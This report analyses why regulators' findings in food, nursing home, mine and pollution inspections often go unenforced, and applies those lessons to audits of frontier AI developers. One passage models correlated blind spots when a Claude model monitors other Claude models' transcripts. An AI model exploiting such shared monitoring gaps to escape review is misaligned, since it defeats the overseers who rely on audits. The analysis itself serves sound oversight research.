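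Similar overall enforcement rates can also have different causes. Railroad inspectors recommend no fine for 97.5% of defects, but their lawyers pursue nearly all the rest. Nursing home regulators impose a sanction for 27% of findings but carry out only about 7% of those sanctions (0.27 × 0.07 ≈ 0.02). Recommending more fines would raise the railroad rate, but imposing more sanctions would do little to raise the nursing home rate if regulators kept withdrawing them as often.

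### Choices about which findings to pursue

Regulators drop many findings because of their **low severity**. Inspectors grade about 94% of nursing home findings below actual harm, and a penalty is very unlikely at those grades. But severity is only part of the explanation. Almost two-thirds of the severe abuse findings of 2017 led to no federal sanction, and the FDA took no action after 22% of the inspections it had given its worst grade. This evidence is correlational, because severe findings also differ from minor ones in other ways.

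The effect of **discretion and cooperative policy** is clearest in aviation. The FAA told its inspectors to prefer agreed corrections, and then closed 71% fewer enforcement actions in 2019 than in 2012. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but the instruction is a convincing one.

Removing regulators' discretion does not always stop findings from dropping out. Kang and Silveira (2021), in *Understanding Disparities in Punishment*, studied 228 wastewater plants in California, where state law sets a minimum fine of $3,000 for each serious or often-repeated breach of a pollution limit. Of the violations of this kind from 2000 to 2002, regional water boards penalised only 42% within four years. Poor detection was not the reason, because the plants had reported most of their violations themselves.

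Some nursing homes avoid sanctions because they have a **right to correct first**. CMS withdraws a sanction if the home complies before the sanction takes effect, and this rule directly causes most of the withdrawals. This rule matters less for severe abuse findings, because regulators imposed no sanction for most of them. Mine operators have to correct a hazard and also pay the fine, so a chance to correct need not cancel the penalty.

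### Limits on what regulators can do

Officials often blame staff shortages. HHS OIG suggests that lower funding may have contributed to the fall in FDA food inspections. Spending on them fell by 6% between 2017 and 2023, while the number of facilities inspected fell by 19%. But HHS OIG also reports that inflation-adjusted spending rose from about $78 million in 2004 to $130 million in 2015, while the number of facilities inspected fell by about 1,000. FDA officials said that staff also had to respond to recalls and trace outbreaks.

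The best causal evidence comes from Gujarat, where doubling inspections doubled citations but did not increase penalties. Inspectors cannot make another office act on the additional violations they find.

**The cost and delay of legal proof** give agencies a reason to prefer letters. The FDA took 6.7 months on average to begin a court action and 2.8 months to begin an administrative one. *Profitable Misconduct* (2026) argues that large companies with ample resources can make enforcement too costly for weaker governments. But the FDA also made little use of the faster powers Congress gave it in 2011, so the slowness of the courts cannot be the main reason it preferred letters. The railroad agency's lawyers also decline very few of the reports they receive. Nobody counts the cases that inspectors never write up because they expect a legal fight, so the evidence on this cause is mostly argument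 and officials' explanations.

**Appeals and settlement** delay and shrink penalties more often than they cancel them. The clearest example is the 2010 backlog of mine cases, though several changes contributed to it at once and the records don't show how much each one added. At meat plants, appeals removed almost no findings.

**Dependence on a firm's output or services** can protect the firm from the harshest sanctions. CMS almost never expelled even the worst nursing homes. Officials cited a shortage of alternatives, though GAO's check of nearby homes cast some doubt on that explanation. *Profitable Misconduct* claims more broadly that political forces may protect "important" corporations. Yet the FAA grounded Boeing aircraft and capped production after the accident of January 2024, even though airlines depend heavily on Boeing. Regulators seem more willing to accept disruption after an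 accident than after a finding.

### Influence, records and return visits

The Gujarat audits give causal evidence of **industry influence** over auditors. The same audit firms reported far more violations at plants that had not chosen or paid them. But auditors do sometimes report against clients who pay them. FTI Consulting gave X nine negative opinions while X was its client, although X then hired another auditor. The evidence of influence over regulators is weaker. FAA officials accepted Southwest's arguments for flying aircraft with gaps in their records, but inspectors could do the same just to save work.

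**Poor records** explain why many violations in California went unpenalised. Until 2005 the water boards' staff typed in the plants' paper reports. A new computer system then let plants report online and linked each violation to its penalty, and in 2006 the state opened an office to support enforcement. Kang and Silveira found that the chance of a penalty within four years doubled, to about 84%, for violations from 2006 to 2011. The average fine for each penalised violation hardly changed, and neither did the boards' budget. When the researchers counted by plant and quarter, and for slightly different years, the rise was smaller, from 59% to 77%.

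This is stronger evidence than an official's explanation, because the researchers allowed for rainfall, plant size and other changes. But it is a before-and-after comparison, and it cannot separate the effect of the computer system from that of the new office. Better records also do not guarantee stronger action. The FSIS computer system had linked a series of repeat violations at one pig slaughter plant, and officials still saw no need to do more.

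Bad records also waste inspectors' time. According to HHS OIG, FDA investigators went to 3,237 permanently closed facilities between 2017 and 2023. They also visited more than 8,700 that were temporarily closed, and 88% of those were not inspected later in that period.

The FDA's **lack of a duty to return** best explains the difference between it and the mines. The FDA had only an internal goal of returning within six months, which it often missed and later cancelled. A mine inspector must confirm the repair before closing a citation. However, this is a correlation between two very different systems, and mine inspectors visit several times a year anyway. A duty is also not enough by itself. State agencies must verify corrections at nursing homes, but many could not show that they had.

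### Persuade first, then escalate

According to the best-known theory of enforcement, dropping a penalty is often good policy. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite argued for combining persuasion with sanctions. Regulators should start at the wide base of an "enforcement pyramid" with advice and warnings, and move up to fines and finally closure if a company doesn't comply. A responsive regulator would have a low penalty rate because most cases would end at the base.

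Nielsen and Parker's *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (2009) noted that researchers had rarely tested responsive regulation as a whole. It distinguished a "tit for tat" version, which matches the response to the company's conduct, from a "restorative justice" version. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020) reviewed 30 articles covering 24 examples. The approach did better than the alternatives in eight examples and worse in six. In the other ten, it made no difference or its effect depended on how officials applied it. Half of the positive results were reported without numbers, and many studies began within five years of the reform. The review also warns that officials may escalate easy cases and avoid hard ones.

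*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) describes how enforcement escalated at a Texas oil refinery after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak in 2011. The refinery became a "high priority violator", a status that brings more inspections and larger fines. In 2012 it was fined for a small release, and the fine was twice what that kind of release had drawn earlier. It lost that status in 2013, after two investments in pollution control.

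Blundell and colleagues modelled how plants weigh such costs, using records of over 2 million plant-quarters from 2007 to 2013. In the published version, they estimate that without escalation, pollution damage would be 164% higher for the same total fines, or fines would have to be 519% higher to keep pollution at its current level. These figures come from simulations, and no agency has tried either policy.

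Shimshack and Ward (2018) seem to contradict this. In their study of American water pollution, one more sanction prevented ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at plants that rarely broke the rules. Such plants respond to the threat, so regulators seldom have to carry it out. Both results can be right, because the air study's working paper found that escalating more steeply than at present would change little. A regulator that already punishes repeat offenders may therefore gain more by making its threat credible to everyone else.

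Research from 2025 and 2026 also doesn't settle which companies regulators should target. Simpson and van Rooij (2026), in *The Criminology of Regulation*, report a review of 33 long-term studies in which a few companies accounted for a disproportionate share of detected violations. That supports focusing on repeat offenders, though regulators may detect more violations at companies they already watch. They also describe Hunter's 2025 study of British environmental records from 2010 to 2021, in which companies that had never offended differed from offenders on several financial measures. Hunter asks whether regulators should reach some companies before their first violation.

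Many agencies have adopted only the base of the pyramid, persuasion. The FDA relied mostly on letters, and the FAA never moved beyond compliance actions against Allegiant Air's contractor. These cases are evidence against persuasion without escalation, which Ayres and Braithwaite did not recommend. The Bangladesh Accord followed their model more closely, and factories corrected most problems. That result is consistent with the theory but doesn't prove it, because there was no comparison group.

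### The harm of rigid enforcement

Bardach and Kagan argued in *Going by the Book* (1982) that flexible enforcement works better than enforcement to the letter, which often produces demands that seem sensible in general but not at a particular site. Their evidence came largely from interviews with officials and businesses. Business managers have an interest in calling rules unreasonable, just as the airline associations had an interest in praising the FAA's policy.

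Later research supports the theory on different grounds. In Kang and Silveira's model, most of the variation in penalties for similar violations comes from differences in plants' compliance costs rather than in how strict their regulators are. Giving every regulator the same preferences would reduce that variation by only 11%. A single penalty schedule for all plants would cut violations by about 6% on average, but it would raise total penalties and lead to more violations at the plants that pose the greatest threat to water. Discretion also did better in the Gujarat simulations.

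However, both models assume that regulators use their discretion to reduce harm at a reasonable cost. The railroad regions that treated the same missing inspection records so differently were probably not adjusting to each railroad's circumstances. Mandatory fines also cause less disruption than Bardach and Kagan's argument might suggest, because most mine fines are small. Small fines also give most operators little reason to fear a reasonable citation.

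### Rare fines and high compliance

The economist Winston Harrington asked in 1988 why companies often complied with environmental rules even though fines were rare and smaller than the cost of complying. *Regulatory Dealing*, a later paper on the same puzzle, describes his answer as a dynamic model, in which a company's conduct affects how the regulator treats it later. An example with invented numbers shows how this can work.

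Suppose complying costs a plant $10,000 a year, and the largest legal fine is $9,000. The regulator inspects plants on a lenient list once every five years and moves any violator to a strict list, without a fine. It inspects plants on the strict list every year, fines violators and returns those that comply to the lenient list. A plant that never complies eventually pays $9,000 a year. A plant that complies only when it is on the strict list pays $10,000 once every six years, or about $1,700 a year. The plant therefore complies in those years, even though the fine is less than the cost of complying, and the regulator never collects a fine.

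This plant complies only one year in six. If the regulator released only one in five complying plants each year, this plant would stay on the strict list for five years on average and comply half the time. That would cost it $5,000 a year, still less than the fines. The length of the strict period therefore matters as much as the size of the fine. Nursing homes could end a sanction with a quick correction, and many relapsed within months, as the first version of the example predicts. The Texas refinery left its strict status only after it paid for new equipment.

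*Regulatory Dealing* offers another explanation, that an agency tolerates violations in some places in return for better compliance in others. A few fines may also deter many companies by building the regulator's reputation. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* found that one more fine for water pollution cut violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. The effect on other plants was almost as strong as on the fined plant. OSHA's press releases had a similar effect on neighbouring workplaces. A low share of penalised findings therefore need not mean weak deterrence if other companies hear about the penalties.

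In some industries, though, the high compliance may not exist. Reports by auditors whom the Gujarat factories paid showed few violations and few closures, as in Harrington's puzzle, but independent engineers found more violations when they measured the pollution again. A regulator therefore needs to know who measured compliance before asking why companies comply without fines.

### Regulatory capture

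The theory of capture holds that regulators come to serve the industry they oversee. Capture would lead to many dropped findings, but so would tolerance and overwork, so a low penalty rate is poor evidence for it. Kang and Silveira tried to set an upper limit on the effect of capture by simulating a regulator that valued clean water highly and faced almost no burden in enforcing the rules. In the simulation, violations fell by half and penalties rose by 77%. Corruption or lack of dedication could explain at most these differences, and probably less, because enforcement is a burden for honest officials too.

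The study is a weak test of regulatory capture by private industry, since local governments run the plants. It does count against the simple claim that the biggest or best-connected plants always escape penalties, because larger plants and those in richer counties were more likely to receive one. The evidence for capture in the other cases is mostly circumstantial. The FAA managers who began the request to return certification powers to Boeing did not know about the open investigations into pressure on Boeing employees, so poor information explains that episode at least as well as capture does.

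### What happens when a regulator closes one stage

Reforms usually target one stage, and findings then often drop out at the next. In Gujarat, the extra inspections closed a gap in detection, but findings then dropped out at the decision on penalties. When CMS required immediate sanctions for repeated harm in nursing homes, cases dropped out through the rule's exceptions and during the notice period. In mines, where inspectors cannot waive a citation, enforcement weakened instead through lower fines, contested cases and extended deadlines.

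California's water boards did better because the law required a fine of at least $3,000 for each serious violation, so officials could not send a letter instead. After the computer system and the enforcement office cleared the backlog, the average penalty per violation rose by 95%, almost entirely because the boards penalised more violations. Serious violations fell from 1.39 per plant per quarter in 2002–2005 to 1.10 in 2009–2014, though some plants had improved their treatment in the meantime.

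## How far these patterns would apply to audits of frontier AI developers

Findings from audits of frontier AI developers would fail to lead to enforcement for many of the same reasons as findings from inspections of food plants, nursing homes and mines. Some of those reasons would apply more strongly to AI companies, because they hire their own auditors, work to standards that are still unsettled and replace their models quickly. Others would apply less, because there are few companies to watch, the press follows them closely and they can often fix software within days.

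### Standards that are still unsettled

An AI auditor who finds a problem often cannot point to a rule it breaks, as a mine inspector can with a broken seat belt. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from several dozen researchers, states that no generally accepted criteria are detailed enough for audits of frontier systems. Existing laws mostly require a company to have a safety policy but specify little about its content, and the companies' own claims are often too vague to verify.

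Vague standards can prevent enforcement at two stages. Auditors who are unsure whether a company has broken a commitment may write nothing down, as many aviation inspectors did in the 1990s. If they do record a violation, the company can dispute what the commitment meant, as OpenAI did when the Midas Project accused it of breaking its own framework.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to make commitments easier to check. The company, or a firm it hires, turns each commitment into an objective and then into a list of controls that a reviewer can mark yes or no. One objective might be that the safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough, stays accurate after release. Its controls could include naming two employees to monitor the safety case and holding a meeting about it after each release.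 The reviewer then tests a random sample of controls.

This would reduce arguments about what a commitment means. But a reviewer can confirm that the meeting took place and still not know whether the safety case is right. Auditors of online platforms had this problem with risk management, where they mostly checked that a documented process existed. The company would also influence which controls go on the list.

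### Auditors whom the companies choose

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. The lowest grade goes to a company that reviews itself, and the highest to an auditor that has an enforceable right of access and is appointed and paid by someone other than the company. Most outside audits of algorithms fall just below the top grade, because a separate organisation does the work but the audited company pays for it.

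The six companies that agreed under the White House Accord to hire auditors by 31 December will choose their own, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord names no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. Brundage and colleagues had urged researchers to look for other ways of paying auditors, and wanted progress by the end of the same year.

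The small number of developers makes it harder for auditors to be independent. Financial auditors treat a client that supplies 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. A firm that audited only the six companies, for equal fees, would get 17% of its fees from each. METR avoids this problem by taking no payment, but it still needs the companies' permission to see anything confidential. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators may soften their criticism to keep their access.

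Auditors who use AI tools may depend on the developer in another way. If the auditor's tool and the audited system share a model, they may share blind spots. Suppose the company misses a fault with probability p_A and the auditor with probability p_B, and the correlation between the two misses is ρ. The chance that both miss it is

p_A × p_B + ρ × √(p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B(1 − p_B))

If two checks each miss 20% of faults and their misses are unrelated, 4% of faults get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% do. When Anthropic searched its transcripts for security incidents, its own model, Claude, reviewed the conversations of other Claude models, so the search was vulnerable to correlated misses.

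A company can still fix the problems described in a confidential report. But other developers cannot learn from the findings, as employers near a fined workplace did from OSHA's press releases, and outsiders cannot tell whether the company has fixed the problems. Confidentiality can also hide bad auditing. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a review of audit systems in other fields, describes a study of factory audits by the accounting firm PwC. The audits missed several major violations, and because they were confidential, other researchers could not check them.

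### Regulators with a few dozen specialists

The EU's AI Office has about 145 staff, of whom roughly 35 supervise the most capable models, according to the Swedish news report *EU blir världens AI-polis* (Dagens PS). Other reports give similar numbers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36 people in the evaluation unit, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* counts 40 working on AI safety. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Office was adding 38 people as its enforcement powers began, some of whom may already be in the other counts.

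Estimates of the staff needed are much higher. Dagens PS puts the number at more than 150, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. EU pay scales make it hard to compete with AI companies for experts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that in 2025 the Office had still not hired a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. By October 2026, the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

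In California and New York, enforcement falls to attorneys general, who have many other laws to enforce. The federal government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, cannot fine developers, and neither can Britain's AI Security Institute. Brundage and colleagues describe the American center as much smaller than the British institute, which has more than 100 technical staff.

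Still, the AI Office has few companies to supervise. Homewood and colleagues counted 12 with a published safety framework in May 2025, so the Office would have about three specialists for each. No agency in the earlier cases, except perhaps the meat inspectorate, could assign so many people to one company. But doubling inspections in Gujarat did not increase penalties, which suggests that staff numbers matter less than what officials do with a finding.

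The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, within four weeks of receiving its powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. In some requests, the Office asked developers about safety, security and independent evaluation. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the Office.

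It is uncertain how far the Office will go beyond asking questions. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes an official who said the Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers, much as the FAA has with airlines. Researchers and campaign groups asked the Commission to impose penalties where appropriate, and one of them argued that the first three to six months would set the tone for years.

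The economic and strategic weight of the companies could also hold the Office back. After the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under another EU law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. An American developer facing a large penalty could expect similar support. Still, Google's weight did not stop the Commission from announcing the fine. The American government is less likely to impose penalties, since Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

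### Models that change before anyone returns

The FDA aimed to return to its worst food plants within six months, and usually took longer. Six months would often be too late for an AI model. METR published its first review of Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, so a follow-up on the FDA's schedule would have been due in September, but by August Anthropic's next risk report already covered newer models. OpenAI paused some work on its Astra model in August and released an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra, three months later. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

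When a company replaces a model, it can close a finding without showing that it removed the cause. The next model may have the same fault, just as machines at Boar's Head were clean one day and dirty the next. Findings about the company itself still apply after a model is replaced. For example, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for contractors for about 11 months, so a follow-up after six months could have caught the problem.

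Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review each major release or serious incident as it happens, and use automated tools to watch for changes in a model's behaviour. An audit's conclusion would lapse when the system changed materially, though there is no agreement yet on which changes are material. Software is also easier to retest than a factory, because an auditor can repeat exactly the same test on the old model, if the developer has kept it, and then run that test on the new one.

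### Few firms, large fines and quick repairs

There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a regulator could track every open finding in a spreadsheet and should lose fewer findings to poor records than California's water boards did. It could still lose some, since FAA inspectors missed repeat violations even within a single company, Boeing.

Large fines should make developers more careful, but they may not increase the share of findings that lead to a penalty. A company facing a fine of 3% of its worldwide turnover has good reason to fight it for years. Mine operators contested far more fines after Congress raised them, and Gujarat's regulator kept its severe penalties mostly for extreme polluters. The most likely result in Europe is a few large, slow cases.

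Press attention has already changed AI products. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how Twitter stopped using an algorithm to crop most image previews after researchers found that it favoured white faces. It also describes Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's test of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, which found that error rates differed between groups. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had updated their products after public audits of this task. Their error rates on gender classification had become more even across groups, but large gaps remained on other tasks. The companies seem to have fixed mainly the problems that the audits had publicised.

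A developer can change a filter or rerun a test quickly, but changing how its managers make decisions takes longer and is harder for outsiders to confirm. The one urgent METR recommendation that OpenAI left partly open, for example, concerned how the company decides that a model is dangerous.

Repeated contact with the same reviewers probably helps at first. METR returned to Anthropic several times in 2026, and some corrections followed within weeks. But familiarity can make reviewers lenient. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, in which auditors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before. Raji and colleagues also found mixed evidence on forcing companies to change auditors, because a new auditor has to learn the business from scratch.

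### Forty imagined findings

Suppose auditors record 40 serious findings at frontier developers in one year. The table applies enforcement rates from the FDA, which could choose its response, and from mine inspections, where citations are mandatory.

| Outcome for 40 findings | FDA rates, 2011–2015 | Mine rates, 2013–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Letter or meeting only | 29 | 0 |
| Binding measure or fine | 2 | 39 |
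| Nothing | 9 | 1 |
| Follow-up check | 4 within six months, 7 never | 28 by the deadline, 39 within two weeks of it |

At the FDA's rates, about one in five companies that received a letter and a return visit would get the worst grade again. If that held for all 29 letters, about six findings would lead to a second failure. At the mine rates, almost every finding would lead to a fine, but at the 2009 average of $790, the fines would total only about $31,000, which a frontier developer would hardly notice.

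Neither column is a forecast. The FDA's rates cover only the worst inspections, each of which could include many violations. Auditors of AI companies would record minor faults too. If they graded findings as nursing home inspectors do, only two or three of the 40 would involve actual harm or worse.

Reaching the mine rates would require a rule clear enough to cite and an official who must cite violations of it. A private auditor can do neither of the things in the second row of the table, so every AI finding would have to pass from the auditor to a regulator, a step that FDA and mine inspections don't involve. Even a legal duty to penalise may not be enough. California's water boards also had to fine serious violations, and at their rates regulators would penalise 17 of the 40 within four years, or 34 after reforms like California's.

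The number 40 is also uncertain. In Gujarat, auditors hired by the plants reported only about a third of the readings over the limit. If AI auditors did the same, 40 real violations would produce about 14 findings. At the FDA's rates, these would lead to ten letters, three cases of no action and perhaps one binding measure. Mandatory fines could make underreporting worse, because auditors would have more reason to leave out findings if each one cost their client money. And if all the findings came from six companies, one company's refusal to cooperate could change the totals as much as CSX alone changed the national railroad figures.

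### What researchers propose, and what they dispute

Many current proposals go back to Raji and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that calling for audits was not enough. They wanted a regulator or an accrediting body to choose auditors, or a central fund to pay the auditors. They also proposed an oversight board, a register of audit results and repeat audits after a product's release. Their evidence came from many industries, and they warned that it was selective and that any one measure might work only alongside others.

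Brundage and colleagues adapt much of this to frontier AI. They want private auditors under a public "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American companies' accounts. They define four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors largely take the company's word, while at the second they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves over several months. The highest levels, at which auditors could detect deliberate deception, are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a first-level audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level one $1 million or more. They consider the evidence too thin to recommend any one way of paying auditors.

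Homewood and colleagues look at voluntary reviews of whether a company follows its own framework, and they leave much more to the company. In their minimal version, the company would publicly acknowledge the review but would not delay anything because of the results. In the most thorough version, it would delay releases only over findings in key areas. The company could also decide where it was noncompliant by selecting the findings it agreed with, which could remove findings before anyone else saw them.

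Researchers also disagree about how much auditing should stay inside the company. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) finds that in-house auditors have better technical knowledge and access, while outside firms look more independent but bring security risks and may have commercial conflicts of interest. Raji and colleagues object to relying on internal audits alone because companies can suppress the results.

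Some critics doubt that audits change much. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and Ojewale (2024) examined audits by regulators, law firms, journalists, academics and others, and found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes a related worry, "audit-washing", in which a powerful company uses an audit to appear accountable when it is not. Raji and colleagues cite the example of the hiring-software company HireVue, which controlled the scope of its audit and the publicity about it.

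The evidence from AI audits so far is mixed. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American testing bodies found problems that developers fixed before release. OpenAI also adopted eight of METR's 17 recommendations. But the companies had invited these reviewers and were probably more willing to listen than a reluctant company would be. Some of the audits that Birhane and colleagues studied did lead to change, so their result does not show that audits are useless. *Can AI be Accountable?* gives one example, the British data regulator's fine against TikTok over its use of children's data.

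### Four proposals and the evidence from other industries

The best evidence for assigning auditors comes from Gujarat, where the same audit firms reported more honestly at plants that had not chosen them. Raji and colleagues cite studies in which car owners who could choose their inspector picked lenient ones. But the Gujarat reform also included central payment and repeat measurements, so assignment alone may achieve less. There may also be too few auditors to assign, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. Rival developers may not want to share an auditor who knows their secrets. Auditors paid by the company they audit can still report violations, as auditors in Europe did at almost every online platform.

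Those platforms must already answer audit findings. Google reported corrections in its reply, while X refused several recommendations. An organization can also agree to fix a problem and then not do it, as the FDA's repeated promises of timely follow-up and some nursing homes' plans of correction show. Under the White House Accord, a committee of each company's board must ensure that the company fixes the problems its auditors identify. The committee could stop managers from ignoring an auditor, but the Accord does not require anyone outside the company to check the fixes.

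Publishing the status of each correction worked fairly well in Bangladesh, where unions and campaigners could see which factories still had locked gates. The main danger, as the records of the Multifabs factory show, is counting a repair as done because the company reported it. Publicity also did not stop American nursing homes from repeating violations after their fines went online in 2011. For AI, a public list of unrepaired security holes would also help attackers, but developers could publish the number, seriousness and age of open findings without the technical details. Raji and colleagues describe another approach from American law, in which the accounting oversight board does not publish the defects it finds at an audit firm if the firm fixes them within 12 months. The period would have to be much shorter for AI, because a model would be out of use before a 12-month deadline.

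Evidence from two cases supports automatic escalation. In the study of American air pollution, simulations without rising penalties gave much worse results, and the Bangladesh Accord required brands to stop buying from factories that would not cooperate. Exceptions weaken it. They let some nursing homes escape immediate sanctions and let mine inspectors extend deadlines instead of issuing withdrawal orders. In AI, the obvious escalation would be to block a company from releasing its next model until it had fixed the last one's faults. Homewood and colleagues warn that a company eager to release might then make an inadequate repair. A new model could also reset the count of repeat findings, as a routine inspection did for nursing homes, so the count would have to follow the company from one model to the next.
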